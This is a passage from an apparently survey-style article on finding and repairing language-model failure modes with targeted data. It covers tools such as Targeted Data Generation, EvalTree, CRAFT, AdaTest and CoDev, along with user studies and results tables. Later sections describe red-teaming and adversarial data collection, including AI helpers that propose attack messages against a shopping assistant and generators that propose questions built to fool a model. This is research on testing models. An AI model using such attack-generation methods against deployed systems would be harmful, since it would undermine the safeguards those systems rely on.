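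On MNLI, the rule favours the version with labels, yet He and colleagues chose the one without. The published averages may cover the wrong clusters. The rule requires an average over the clusters with the highest error rates, which are the ones people would repair, but elsewhere the paper defines GC and IC as averages over all clusters. The values appear beside charts of all 35 clusters for SST and all 100 for MNLI, and He and colleagues don't say which average they used. If the averages cover all clusters, they include many with no errors, where accuracy cannot rise. An average GC of 0.028 over 100 clusters could then mean 0.28 in ten of them and zero in the rest. The published values therefore can't show which version the rule would have chosen for the worst clusters.

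He and colleagues give a different reason for their choice. Clusters with a single label consisted almost entirely of errors or almost entirely of correct answers. Suppose the right answer in one cluster is always "follows" and the model always says "does not follow". Retraining on part of the cluster makes "follows" more likely everywhere, which raises the score on the remaining examples even if the model has learned nothing about what distinguishes them. This is a good reason to distrust a high GC, but the formula doesn't capture it, and on MNLI the shortcut did so little damage overall that it barely affected IC.

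The GC estimates for individual clusters are also rough, because SST had 436 sentences for 35 clusters, or about 12 each.

### When the labels are wrong

The method was also useful on QQP, a dataset of paired questions from the website Quora, where it indicated that no new data should be added. The task is to say whether the two questions in a pair are duplicates. Every way of clustering the pairs produced very high interference, and He and colleagues saw no real benefit when they tried adding data anyway.

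The clusters contain similar question pairs with opposite labels. The dataset labels "Why is Deadpool so overrated" and "Is Deadpool overrated" as duplicates, but "What makes life worth living?" and "Is life worth it?" as different. Training on one group therefore contradicts the labels in another. The sensible repair is to correct the existing labels, and having an annotator write more examples of the same kind would have wasted effort.

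People's preferences can create a false failure mode in the same way. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote for the better of two models' replies. GPT-4 ranked below much weaker models on a group of requests about sensitive communication. Many of these requests were toxic, and GPT-4 tended to refuse them. When only one of the two replies was toxic, voters preferred the toxic one 87% of the time in this group, compared with 51% across the site. A developer who treated the low ranking as a fault to repair would have trained GPT-4 to be more toxic.

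### Twelve people and GPT-3

To collect new data for SST and MNLI, He and colleagues then recruited 12 people from universities and industry who had experience with text-generating models. They gave each person one cluster with a high error rate and 90 minutes to work on it. Two people worked on SST and ten on MNLI.

Each participant read the cluster's sentences and could divide them into smaller groups. At the participant's request, GPT-3 wrote similar sentences. The participant then gave each new sentence the correct label, and those the target model had labelled differently entered the training set.

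The researchers also trained a small local model on each cluster and showed participants the suggestions on which it disagreed with the target model. These disagreements often reveal something the target model has yet to learn about the cluster. Work on a cluster ended once the two models mostly agreed. For retraining, the researchers mixed the new examples with a random sample of the target model's original training data.

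Several clusters had a recognisable theme. One SST cluster contained mixed reviews in which one sentiment was stronger, such as praise for a "morose and humorless horror movie". In an MNLI cluster, the model treated suspicion as fact. It labelled "Communists infiltrated Washington during the Cold War" as following from a premise that many Americans had only suspected this.

The table gives accuracy in per cent on separate test data. The cluster columns are averages over the two SST and ten MNLI clusters that people worked on.

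| Training | SST clusters | SST overall | MNLI clusters | MNLI overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 81.45 | 93.77 | 60.57 | 93.46 |
| More weight on the worst clusters | 80.37 | 93.49 | 58.57 | 93.46 |
| Automatic paraphrases of the clusters | 80.02 | 92.26 | 53.32 | 86.45 |
| Existing examples from the clusters | 80.45 | 93.89 | not reported | not reported |
| GPT-3 examples based on random sentences | 78.91 | 93.17 | not reported | not reported |
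| Full method, one cluster at a time | 83.60 | not reported | 65.03 | not reported |
| Full method, all clusters together | 83.00 | 94.32 | 64.85 | 93.62 |

The fourth and fifth rows each show results with one part of the method removed. Finding the clusters and retraining on their existing sentences slightly lowered SST cluster accuracy, and generating examples from random sentences lowered it more. Only the combination helped, which is good evidence that the new data has to target a weakness. Paraphrasing lowered overall accuracy on MNLI by 7 points, which shows the risk of careless automation.

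The average gains are less reliable than they look because some of the clusters are tiny. On the worst MNLI cluster, the original model scored 51.85%, which is consistent with 14 correct answers out of 27. After training on all the new data, it scored 59.26%, which would be 16 out of 27. On another cluster, a rise from 53.85% to 61.54% could be one extra correct answer out of 13. These counts are only inferences, because the reported scores are averages over five training runs. The table's averages across clusters also give a cluster of 13 as much weight as one of several hundred.

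When each cluster was repaired separately, five of the ten MNLI clusters improved, four stayed the same and one got worse. When the data for all the clusters was combined, seven improved and three stayed the same. The overall gain was about two sentences out of 436 on SST and about eight pairs out of 4,908 on MNLI. These figures are better evidence that the repairs did no overall harm than that they produced an overall improvement.

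Repairs can still interfere with one another. He et al. suggest that what a model learns about "American" in technology reviews might conflict with what it learns about the word in international relations. Ribeiro and Lundberg had found that adding data for one group can badly hurt performance on others, and GC and IC were a response to that problem. But the method measures each cluster's effect only on the original data, so it can miss a conflict between two repairs. On MNLI, He et al. dealt with such conflicts by using two original examples for every new one.

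The experiment has no version in which a model labels GPT-3's suggestions, so it doesn't show whether the 12 participants were needed. He et al. also recommend the method only as a last step. A model with many weak clusters probably needs better general training first.

### Capability trees

Clustering all the examples at one level requires deciding how broad the classes should be, and a capability tree postpones that decision. The root contains every question in a test, the first branches might be algebra and geometry, and each branch divides into narrower skills until it reaches individual questions. Zeng and colleagues build such a tree in four stages.

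1. A language model describes the skill that each question requires, without mentioning the question's details.
2. Another model turns each description into a list of numbers.
3. Software applies k-means clustering to the whole collection, trying between two and ten groups and keeping the number that separates them best. It then divides each group in the same way.
4. Working upwards from the questions, a language model writes a description of each branch that covers everything beneath it.

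The target model's results then give an accuracy for every branch. On a mathematics test, GPT-4o mini correctly answered 75.1% of questions about counting combinations and arrangements but only 49.1% of those about analysing shapes with trigonometry.

A low score on a few questions may be bad luck, so the program applies a binomial test. It calculates the probability that a model whose true accuracy equals a chosen threshold would score this low or lower by chance, and counts the model as weak only if that probability is under 5%. If the threshold is 40%, a model with 4 right answers out of 20 does not count as weak, because the probability is 5.1%. A model with 20 right answers out of 100 has the same accuracy but does count as weak, because the probability is far below 5%.

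The program selects a branch only if its larger sub-branches are weak too. If a model does well at basic arithmetic but badly at abstract algebra, "algebra" is too broad a description of the problem, and the search moves down a level. Zeng and colleagues don't correct for the number of tests, so a tree with hundreds of branches will probably produce some false alarms.

The EvalTree paper tested whether the selected weaknesses were useful by having GPT-4o mini write 128 training examples for each of several strategies. The generic strategy asked for examples of mathematics or data-science programming in general. The others asked for examples of specific weaknesses identified by EvalTree or by one of two earlier methods. The EvalTree-guided examples raised Llama 3.1 8B from 48.70% to 52.42% on the mathematics test and DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B from 29.20% to 36.90% on the programming test. These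 results are averages over five training runs, with standard errors of about 0.3 points, so the gains are unlikely to be due to chance. The mathematics gain was 2.5 times that of the generic strategy.

A few hundred examples may be close to the useful limit for this kind of repair. When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on failures that ProbeLLM found, the benefit grew up to about 150 to 200 examples and then shrank slightly, perhaps because the additional failures were too similar. Accuracy on ordinary questions stayed about the same throughout.

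### Whether weak branches stay weak

In *TIDE*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a tree's diagnosis holds for new questions. For each of four benchmarks, they built trees from 1,500 questions and checked them on another 1,500. The target models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In 18 of 20 combinations of model and benchmark, EvalTree's weakest branches also had below-average accuracy on the new questions. But the order of the weaknesses was unstable. The correlation between the old and new rankings was below 0.5 in 12 of the 19 cases where they could calculate it, and in one case it was −0.87, almost a complete reversal.

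EvalTree groups questions by the skills they seem to require and looks at the target model's answers only afterwards, whereas TIDE uses the answers to build the tree. A language model proposes several ways to divide the questions without seeing any answers, and the program favours the division that makes a model's results most consistent within each group. It also looks for groups on which the models differ from one another. TIDE's rankings had correlations of 0.70 or more in all 20 cases. Many are round tenths, as would happen if a tree had only four or five weak branches to rank, so individual values are imprecise.

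Chen and colleagues did not retrain any models, so it is not yet known whether more stable weaknesses lead to better repairs. But an unstable ranking is a problem for a developer who can afford to address only two or three failure modes, and a second sample of questions is a cheap precaution.

### Marking criteria instead of questions

A question can require several skills, and a wrong answer doesn't show which failed. *CRAFT* (Gupta, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with rubrics, which are lists of criteria for marking an answer. A rubric for a financial question might require the answer to identify the right line in the accounts, calculate a ratio correctly and state the units. The researchers work at Scale AI and are not the group that built Bloom.

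CRAFT builds its tree from 20,443 criteria attached to 1,161 legal and financial questions. A judge model decides whether the target model's answer meets each criterion, and each branch's score is the average pass rate of the criteria under it. The program looks for branches with more than 30 criteria and a very low pass rate, gradually relaxing the limit until it has enough branches. Once it picks a branch, it excludes the branches above and below it so that it doesn't count the same weakness twice.

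For every weak branch, a model wrote 40 new questions and a teacher model answered them. Gupta and colleagues compared the result with two controls, each with the same budget of about 1,000 examples. One chose weaknesses with EvalTree, and the other, called Random, started from questions drawn at random from the same subject. The table shows average accuracy in per cent on seven legal and six financial benchmarks, none of which were used in the diagnosis.

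| Subject | Model | Random | EvalTree | CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | Qwen3-4B | 49.9 | 51.7 | 53.0 |
| Legal | Qwen3-8B | 61.2 | 62.1 | 61.5 |
| Legal | Gemma-3-4B | 51.4 | 50.7 | 51.7 |
| Legal | Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9 | 48.2 | 51.0 |
| Finance | Qwen3-4B | 37.6 | 40.8 | 46.0 |
| Finance | Qwen3-8B | 44.1 | 43.5 | 45.1 |
| Finance | Gemma-3-4B | 38.4 | 38.6 | 39.8 |
| Finance | Llama-3.1-8B | 36.6 | 36.0 | 42.5 |

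CRAFT came first in seven of the eight comparisons and beat Random by about 3 points on average. EvalTree beat Random in only five, by an average of 0.7 points. Targeting therefore seems to help, but the gain depends heavily on how accurately the method identifies the weakness.

Four of CRAFT's eight leads over Random are 1.4 points or less, and it is hard to tell whether leads that small are real. The researchers measured variation by having each trained model answer the benchmarks several times, but they did not repeat the training, which can also give different results between runs. A further experiment, on whether it is better to pick all the weaknesses from one level of the tree, gives a rough idea of the uncertainty. In that experiment, CRAFT with Qwen3-4B scored 50.4% on the legal benchmarks, compared with 53.0% in the main results.

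The averages also hide tasks on which CRAFT did worse than Random. With Qwen3-8B, CRAFT scored 82.1% on classifying the sentiment of financial texts, against 71.8% for Random, but only 36.5 on questions that combine tables and text, against 48.8 for Random. The results don't include scores from before fine-tuning, so we can't tell whether CRAFT damaged the model's ability to answer such questions or improved it less than Random did, or how much the models gained overall.

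A model wrote all the training data for both EvalTree and CRAFT. The experiments therefore support aiming data at weaknesses, but they support a pipeline run entirely by models just as well as one that uses human-written data. Gupta and colleagues note that people could write the examples instead, but did not test this.

### Good aim or a narrow focus

Unlike random data, targeted data concerns the model's weaknesses and concentrates on a few subjects. A comparison with random data can't separate the effects of these two differences. Dobhal and Singh (2026) separated them in *Concentration, Not Uncertainty*, using a model that had to outline camouflaged animals. They added 1,000 artificial pictures to its 4,447 training images. In the targeted version, most of the new pictures resembled groups of photographs on which the model had been least certain.

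The score runs from 0 to 1, and the models in the study reach about 0.7. Over eight training runs, the targeted pictures beat randomly chosen ones by 0.0024, well short of the 0.0069 the researchers required to rule out chance. Replacing the model's uncertainty with its true error rate on each group, which a developer would not normally know, didn't help either. The researchers then reversed the uneven distribution, so that most pictures went to the groups on which the model was most certain. This version had the highest average score in all four comparisons, although the differences were again small enough to be chance.

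Outlining animals is very different from answering questions, and the experiment could have missed a small benefit. It is useful mainly for its control, which concentrates the data just as much but in the wrong places. None of the language experiments includes exactly this control. Zeng and colleagues come closest, because they compare EvalTree with two earlier methods that supplied the same number of weaknesses and led to smaller gains. This makes it unlikely that concentration alone explains EvalTree's advantage, although the other methods' descriptions were often broader, so their data may have been less concentrated.

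Dobhal and Singh also recommend measuring how much of the error lies between clusters and how much lies within them, which requires no training. If every cluster has about the same error rate, no particular cluster stands out as a target for repair.

### Putting the class into words

An annotator needs a description of the failure mode, and an automatically generated one may be wrong. Stringham and colleagues tested four methods of generating descriptions on failure patterns the researchers already knew, which were the school subjects and curriculum standards where each model had a high error ratio. Another model rated how well the closest generated description matched each known pattern, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match). Its ratings agreed closely with a person's.

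The simplest method was to give GPT-4o all the failed questions and ask what they had in common. Its average ratings ranged from 2.9 to 4.5, depending on the target model and the subject. A method that clustered the questions first and then described each cluster never exceeded 3.25. The researchers read the descriptions and found that those rated 4 were usually detailed enough to use, while those rated 3 often omitted something important and could mislead. The ratings may be too generous because they don't penalise invented patterns.

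The researchers then tested whether people could use such descriptions. Twenty participants said whether they would rely on a language model to answer each of 20 multiple-choice questions. They then read descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses and went through the same questions again. Eighteen of the 20 became better at predicting when the model would fail, and the average improvement was large. An earlier study had found no benefit from this kind of teaching, but it measured how many questions people answered correctly with the model's help, and someone who rightly distrusts the model may still not know the answer.

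All the participants received the teaching and saw the same questions twice, so practice may account for some of the improvement. Accuracy in predicting failures rose from 60% to 92% for elementary mathematics but fell from 64% to 12% for moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% for machine learning. Where accuracy fell, participants seem to have applied descriptions to questions that didn't clearly match them. An annotator working from a description alone could make the same mistake and write examples that fall outside the failure mode. Also showing annotators the original sentences, as He and colleagues did, should make this less likely.

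## People choose and check tests that a model proposes

Annotators who write examples from a description have to invent them as well as get them right. AdaTest, a tool that Ribeiro and Lundberg built at Microsoft in 2022, instead uses a language model to propose test inputs aimed at the target model's weak points. A person accepts the valid ones and sorts them into classes, and the accepted tests then serve as targeted data. Targeted Data Generation, which followed a year later, divides the work in much the same way, with 12 people labelling GPT-3's suggestions.

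### The testing loop

In AdaTest, a test is an input and an expectation about the answer. The expectation can be loose, such as that a sentiment classifier must not call "I am a racial minority" negative. The software gives each test a failure score, which in this case rises with the classifier's confidence in "negative". Tests are stored in folders called topics, which can contain narrower topics.

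1. The software picks seven tests from the topic the person has opened and puts them in a list.
2. GPT-3 continues the list with one new test. The software repeats this, typically collecting 25 to 150 proposals.
3. The target model answers all of them, and the software sorts them by failure score.
4. The person reads the top few, accepts those that are valid and on topic, and may group them into subtopics.
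5. The accepted tests join the pool from which the software picks the next seven.

The software favours tests with high failure scores and puts the highest-scoring ones last in the prompt, where they influence GPT-3 most. Each round therefore tends to start from stronger failures than the one before. In a later study, one participant accepted a series of suggestions about disappointing food. The classifier gave "This is not good" a 0% chance of being positive, "I didn't think the pizza was any good" a 28% chance and, later in the series, "I didn't think the eggs were very good" a 94% chance.

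A search that rewards failure can get stuck on one subject, as the reinforcement-learning generator did with its questions about being invisible. To reduce this risk, AdaTest adds random noise to the scores, skips tests at random a quarter of the time, and penalises any test that resembles one already in the list. It also prompts GPT-3 for one test at a time, because long lists drift towards a single subject. The person can open a different topic too.

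Ribeiro and Lundberg's main example begins with sentences about identity that had revealed no failures in commercial classifiers. In the first round, Microsoft's classifier rated "I am a racial minority" as negative. It also rated "I am tired of being silenced" as negative, but that sentence is negative, so the person rejected the test. A loop without a person would have counted it as a failure and trained the classifier to get it wrong. The person then made a subtopic for immigration, which at first held only borderline cases, and the next round produced clear failures such as "I am an undocumented new hire".

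A finished set of topics is also a good starting point for testing other models. Google's classifier passed all the immigration tests, but one more round of suggestions revealed that it rated "I am an immigrant myself" as negative.

### A repair that causes a new error

Developers then fine-tune the target model on the accepted tests, mixed with its original training data, and the person runs the testing loop again on the repaired model. Ribeiro and Lundberg call this cycle of testing, fixing and retesting the debugging loop.

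The classifier that overcorrected on immigration, described earlier, comes from the researchers' trial of this loop. The immigration examples in the first round of fine-tuning had all been neutral, so the model had learned the shortcut of calling almost every statement about immigration neutral, including "I am against all deportations" and "I oppose the Muslim ban". The researchers added the new failures to the training data and fine-tuned the model again, after which it classified both neutral and non-neutral statements about immigration correctly.

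The right label for "I oppose the Muslim ban" depends on the classifier's purpose. "Negative" fits a model meant to detect whether people are for or against something, according to Microsoft's account. GPT-3 can't determine that purpose, so a person has to choose the label. According to the same account, a second round isn't guaranteed to remove every shortcut, but in the researchers' experience a few rounds greatly reduced new errors.

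A shortcut can be hard to predict even for someone looking for it. In another repair, the target model was trained to label "How do I become more patient?" and "How do I become less irritable?" as duplicates. Afterwards, it also labelled two questions as duplicates when one asked how to become more of something and the other asked how to become more of its opposite. It also treated "more British" and "less American" as equivalent.

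### How many more failures people find

In the first user study, ten people with a background in machine learning tested a commercial sentiment classifier and GPT-2, an early text generator. For each task, they had eight minutes and four sample tests that the model already passed. They found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList, the method based on hand-written templates. The researchers randomised the order of the tools, gave CheckList a matching interface, and excluded invalid tests and near-duplicates from the count. A participant found fewer failures with AdaTest only once, by a single test. However, failures per minute do not show how many separate failure modes the participants found.

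The second study involved 24 people with no technical background, half of them progressive and half conservative. They looked for acceptable political statements that Perspective, a tool for moderating online comments, would mark as toxic. For each of two topics, they spent five minutes using an improved version of Dynabench, where they wrote every test themselves, and then ten minutes using AdaTest. They found about ten times as many failures per minute with AdaTest.

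Participants always used AdaTest second, so practice may explain part of their better results with it. Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that practice could account for at most a factor of 2.5, the amount by which the Dynabench results improved between the first topic and the second. AdaTest would then still be about four times as productive. The effect of practice was probably smaller than this, since by the second topic participants had practised for 15 minutes, ten of them with AdaTest. But the two topics may not have been equally difficult.

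Part of the benefit comes from having a model write the tests and part from steering it towards failures. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) separates the two to some extent in an experiment with images. It adapts the method into a tool called AdaVision, which searches five billion pictures for ones that match a description. The user marks a few results as passes or failures, and the next search moves towards the failures. Forty users each tried the tool with and without this steering, in random order. They found nearly twice as many failures with steering. Twelve users found at least two separate failure modes with steering, compared with one without it.

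Gao and colleagues also compared people against an automatic method, which none of the AdaTest studies did. Domino, a program from 2022, groups a classifier's errors and writes a caption for each group. For six kinds of object, the researchers took 30 descriptions from AdaVision sessions and 30 from each of two versions of Domino, then collected new pictures to match them. The classifier failed on 28.5% of the pictures for AdaVision's descriptions, and on 8.6% and 7.3% for those from the two Domino versions. Those averages exclude descriptions that made no sense or missed the object, which made up 62% of one Domino version's output and 33% of the other's.

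This is good evidence that a person helped, but it doesn't isolate what the person contributed, because Domino had only the errors in an existing test set, while AdaVision's users could search billions of pictures. Later automatic methods such as EvalTree have also found weaknesses that held up on new questions.

### Whether the repairs work

Ribeiro and Lundberg tested the debugging loop on two RoBERTa models, one for spotting duplicate questions and one for sentiment. For each model, they chose six topics on which it often failed. For the CheckList repair, they took 50 template-based examples per topic. For AdaTest, they started with five examples and continued until new failures became hard to find. This took about three rounds for duplicate questions and four for sentiment, and produced averages of 42 and 56 tests per topic.

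The table shows accuracy (%) after training on all six topics. PAWS and DynaSent are difficult datasets from outside the models' original training data.

| Test data | Original model | CheckList data | AdaTest data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate questions, ordinary | 91.9 | 91.0 | 91.1 |
| Duplicate questions, PAWS | 44.4 | 32.9 | 53.8 |
| Sentiment, ordinary | 76.8 | 76.3 | 75.8 |
| Sentiment, DynaSent | 62.0 | 63.0 | 67.0 |

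Training on AdaTest data raised accuracy on PAWS by more than 9 points, while CheckList data lowered it by more than 11. The AdaTest result was still only 53.8%, which is poor for a task with two possible answers. Training on AdaTest data also lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by 0.8 points, a small but statistically significant drop.

Training on CheckList data often fixed the model on one topic but made it worse on another, which rarely happened with AdaTest data. This may be partly because CheckList's templates produce similarly structured sentences. But AdaTest data from the first round alone also tended to make the model worse on other topics, even though it was more varied, which suggests that retesting is an important part of the method. Quantity seems to matter less, since training on thousands of labelled examples from Polyjuice, a program that makes small changes to existing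 sentences, lowered the PAWS score to 37.8%.

The AdaVision study checked unusually carefully whether fixing a classifier's weak topics made it worse on related ones. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned an image classifier on 600 pictures from the 30 weak topics, and its accuracy on new pictures from those topics rose from 72.6% to 91.2%. They also tested 19 neighbouring topics where accuracy would probably fall if the classifier had learned a shortcut. For example, the classifier had mistaken lemons beside tea for consommé, so they checked that it could still recognise consommé. Accuracy on these neighbouring topics did not fall. But fine-tuning on 600 ordinary pictures of the same objects also raised accuracy on the weak topics, to 82.5%, which was more than half of the gain from the targeted pictures.

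### The product team

The most informative comparison comes from a team at a large software company that was building a model to find tasks, such as "I will run the experiment tomorrow", in emails and meeting notes. The team had labelled data by hand, tested the model with CheckList and used GPT-3 to write extra examples for the faults it found. AdaTest used the same version of GPT-3, so the comparison is between two ways of using it.

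After a five-minute demonstration, two members of the team spent an hour looking for failures. They found several kinds they had never considered and some they thought they had fixed, such as treating "John will wait for the decision" as a task. One of them then ran the debugging loop for about three hours. Teaching the model that "the experiment will be run next week" is a task made it wrongly label "the event will be attended by the dean" as a task too. The next round corrected this.

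Ribeiro and Lundberg then labelled two new datasets from sources the team had not used for training. They measured performance with the F1 score, 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of flagged sentences that are tasks and R is the share of tasks that the model flags. The table gives the scores as percentages.

| Training data | First dataset | Second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| No extra examples | 51.4 | 54.4 |
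| The team's own GPT-3 examples | 65.6 | 66.0 |
| AdaTest examples | 77.3 | 76.5 |

A gain of more than 10 points on both datasets is large, and the team had good reason to do well with its own method. Still, the comparison leaves much uncontrolled. AdaTest came second, when the team already knew many of the model's faults. Ribeiro and Lundberg don't report how many examples each method produced, and only one person on one team did the repair. The methods also differ in several ways at once, since AdaTest ranks suggestions by failure, has a person filter them and retests after every repair. The team suspected that its earlier examples had taught the model shortcuts because it had not retested in the same way.

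Both methods involved people, so the result doesn't show whether a model could have done the filtering. Microsoft's account compares four hours of AdaTest with three months of development, but those months included building the original model, which AdaTest then improved.

### Failures that remain after testing stops

AdaTest's users stop when failures become hard to find, but this may only mean that the generator has stopped proposing new kinds of test. In *Collaborative Development of NLP models*, Khani and Ribeiro (2023) used their own tool, CoDev, on the six duplicate-question topics that AdaTest had supposedly fixed, and quickly found about five more kinds of error in each.

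Like Targeted Data Generation, CoDev looks for sentences on which the target model disagrees with a small local model trained only on one topic. At least one of the models is wrong about each such sentence, so a person's label will correct an error. CoDev also checks for damage to earlier repairs. Whenever someone adds a topic, it compares the retrained target model with the local models for all the older topics and asks people to label any new disagreements.

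To measure that damage, Khani and Ribeiro chose two pairs of topics that seemed likely to interfere with each other. They trained one model on the first topic of a pair and another on both topics, then labelled 50 sentences on which the two models disagreed.

| Effect of adding the second topic | AdaTest data | CoDev data |
|---|---|---|
| First pair: answers broken | 24 of 50 | 7 of 50 |
| First pair: answers corrected | 2 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
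| Second pair: answers broken | 18 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| Second pair: answers corrected | 18 of 50 | 20 of 50 |

The sentences came only from cases where the models disagreed, so these figures don't measure how often a user would meet a broken answer. CoDev also started from AdaTest's data and added to it, and the extra labels may explain some of its advantage. Even so, breaking 24 answers while correcting 2 is a bad result for two topics that had each been judged repaired.

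Another experiment shows that more data can strengthen a shortcut. The researchers started with ten product reviews in which every mention of "battery life" was positive and every mention of "my skin" was negative. Adding 50 more reviews with the same bias lowered accuracy on a balanced set from 82.6% to 80.7%. Adding 50 examples chosen by CoDev instead raised it to 94.5%, because the search led to reviews that broke the pattern. A strong classifier supplied the labels, so the experiment tested the choice of examples but not how well people would label them.

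### Giving people more control

People steer AdaTest mostly by accepting or rejecting its suggestions. *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) introduced a new version, AdaTest++, that lets people ask for what they want in ordinary language. Rastogi and colleagues also watched six researchers who study algorithmic harm and turned the researchers' strategies into fill-in-the-blank requests, such as asking for a sentence in a certain style about a certain subject.

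Six practitioners then spent half an hour testing either a commercial sentiment classifier or a question-answering bot based on GPT-3. They found an average of 0.83 failures per minute, within the range of 0.6 to 2 in the earlier AdaTest studies. Those studies gave people a narrower subject, but this one had no control group, so it can't show whether the additions helped. The testers wrote roughly a fifth of the failing tests themselves for the classifier and over a third for the bot. They created 27 topics in total, only two of which overlapped, which is a good reason to use more than one tester.

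More control also gave people more chances to confirm what they already believed. One participant suspected a bias against Mormons and asked only for sentences showing such bias, without checking whether the classifier handled other sentences about Mormons correctly. Two others were looking for arithmetic mistakes and didn't save the questions that the bot got right, which would have helped guard against shortcuts during a repair.

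### Who is fit to judge a test

The study of political statements also tested whether one person can judge on behalf of another. Participants wrote acceptable comments for their own side, then wrote as if they belonged to the other side. Six other people checked whether they might post the comments written for their own side. They approved comments by people who shared their politics about twice as often as comments by people pretending to. A developer who trained on the role-played comments would teach the model one group's idea of how another group talks. Although there were only six judges, the difference is large enough to take seriously.

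*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), from Google DeepMind, applied the same idea to rating a chatbot's replies. When an attack concerned a demographic group, members of that group normally judged whether the reply was hateful or stereotyped. Medical professionals and fact-checkers judged replies in their own fields. For comparison, the researchers gave some of the conversations about demographic groups to outsiders, and found that members of the group gave more sensitive labels. More sensitive labels aren't necessarily more accurate, but people who have heard a stereotype about themselves are more likely to recognise it.

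Even well-chosen judges disagree. Weidinger and colleagues had two people rate each conversation on a four-point scale and explain their reasons. If the ratings were at least two points apart, a third person read both explanations and then rated the conversation. The researchers kept all three ratings, so a developer can see which cases people found hard.

Some tests have no clear answer. AdaTest++ added a "Not Sure" button, and participants used it for sentences such as "She is an illegal immigrant", which the classifier had rated negative. In a small trial of CoDev, all four users eventually reached sentences they could not label. Khani and Ribeiro take this as a sign that the clear cases had been dealt with. It may also mean that the developer has to decide on a policy before anyone can write useful training data. CoDev can reveal that two users want different answers, but it has no way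 to resolve the disagreement.

### The method on a newer model

In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) tried a similar division of work on a shopping assistant built on Gemini 2.5, a Google model from 2025. The 71 testers were students, most of whom had never done red teaming. Each spent 12 minutes working alone and 12 minutes with three AI helpers. One suggested messages to send, another pointed out possible failures in the replies, and the third drafted a report. About half the students worked alone first, so practice can't explain the overall result, though it might explain the result of the AdaTest study.

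The average success rate rose from 4.0% to 14.2% of messages. Students also tried more kinds of attack on average (3.3 compared with 2.5), although the class as a whole had tried every kind even without help. Thirty-five students found nothing with or without the helpers. Even messages that students wrote themselves succeeded more often when the helpers were available (12.9% compared with 4.4%), perhaps because the suggestions taught them what to try. Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaTeaming*, similarly report that suggestions gave 11 industry practitioners new ideas even when the practitioners didn't follow them closely.

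The students decided what counted as a success, and the second helper may have influenced them. It flagged 275 of the 310 replies in the assisted sessions, and the student recorded the same type of failure for 96% of those. The records are also hard to reconcile, since students rated 133 of the 310 replies as high or critical in severity but counted only 51 as successful attacks. They submitted 150 of the 160 drafted reports unchanged.

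AdaTest worked only if its reviewers rejected bad suggestions. The students could accept a finished judgement and move on, and many seem to have done so. Park and colleagues distinguish help that gives people something to think about from help that does the thinking for them. If a person is in the pipeline for their judgement, it is sensible to ask for it before showing them the model's. The helpers and the shopping assistant also ran on the same family of models, so they may share weaknesses that a passive reviewer would not catch.

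Park and colleagues did not retrain the assistant, so their study tests only the search for failures. They also interviewed four people who evaluate AI systems for online retail and who wanted something close to the debugging loop. One asked whether she could replay a successful attack after a fix, which is a useful check as long as the attack hasn't gone into the training data. Another said of the change in the work, "Our jobs are to manage the red teaming agents." That includes tracking the agents' versions, because a lower failure count may come from a change in the agent that does the scoring.

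## People write examples with a model's suggestions

AdaTest users mostly judge sentences that a model has written. A developer can instead have people write the examples with the help of a model's suggestions, which they can accept, rewrite or ignore. A person remains responsible for every example but may need less time to write it.

In *Models in the Loop*, Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021) tested the use of a model's suggestions in adversarial data collection, the Dynabench method in which people write examples to try to fool a model. Writing these examples takes longer than ordinary writing.

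### Suggesting questions to crowd workers

The crowd workers read short passages from Wikipedia. For each passage, they wrote five questions and highlighted the words that answered each one. The target model was a version of ELECTRA, a language model that reads a passage and picks out an answer. It had already trained on questions designed to fool earlier models, so it was hard to catch out. A separate model, the generator, suggested questions. A typical question came about like this:

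1. The worker highlights an answer in the passage, such as the speed of an ice hockey shot.
2. The generator suggests a question with that answer.
3. The worker accepts the question, edits it, asks for another or writes a different one.
4. As on Dynabench, the worker sees whether the target model answered correctly, and other people check the question. The author receives a bonus if the question is valid and fooled the model.

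The generator can write many questions for one answer, so the researchers compared three rules for choosing which to show first:

- Likelihood selection starts with the questions to which the generator gives the highest probability. These tend to be simple and well formed.
- Adversarial selection starts with the questions on which the target model's answer has the fewest words in common with the correct one.
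- Uncertainty selection starts with the questions on which the target model has the least confidence in its answer.

A nonsensical question can also confuse the target model, so adversarial and uncertainty selection were likely to produce worse suggestions. Bartolo and colleagues thought this might not matter, because people might find it easier to fix a confusing question than to make a clear one harder.

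The experiment had twenty settings. In two, people worked unaided, either writing ordinary questions or trying to fool the target model. In three, people writing ordinary questions received suggestions under one of the three selection rules. In nine, people trying to fool the target model received suggestions, and each setting paired one of the three rules with one of three generators. The generators were trained on SQuAD (a large set of ordinary questions), AdversarialQA (questions people wrote to fool earlier models) or both. The remaining six settings added suggestions for which answer to highlight and omitted the generator trained only on SQuAD.

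The researchers assigned workers to settings at random and collected 2,000 validated questions in each, or 40,000 in all.

### Faster writing and more failures

The validated model error rate is the share of questions that the target model answers wrongly and the checkers confirm as valid. The time per validated model-fooling example is how long a worker needs to produce one such question. Dividing the median time per question by the error rate gives only a rough estimate of this time. For unaided adversarial writing, the estimate is about 3,300 seconds, but the published figure is 4,863, perhaps because the median gives little weight to questions that took very long to write.

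All the assisted settings in the table use the generator trained on AdversarialQA.

| Setting | Median seconds per question | Validated model error rate | Seconds per validated model-fooling example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary writing, unaided | 57.2 | 0.63% | 11,537 |
| Adversarial writing, unaided | 61.5 | 1.86% | 4,863 |
| Suggested questions, likelihood | 54.2 | 3.09% | 2,458 |
| Suggested questions, adversarial | 63.9 | 6.30% | 1,262 |
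| Suggested questions and answers, likelihood | 38.5 | 5.63% | 988 |
| Suggested questions and answers, adversarial | 44.2 | 9.46% | 668 |

An unaided worker needed about 81 minutes to produce one valid question that fooled the target model. With suggested questions and answers under adversarial selection, this fell to about 11 minutes. The fastest setting also reduced the time per question by 37%.

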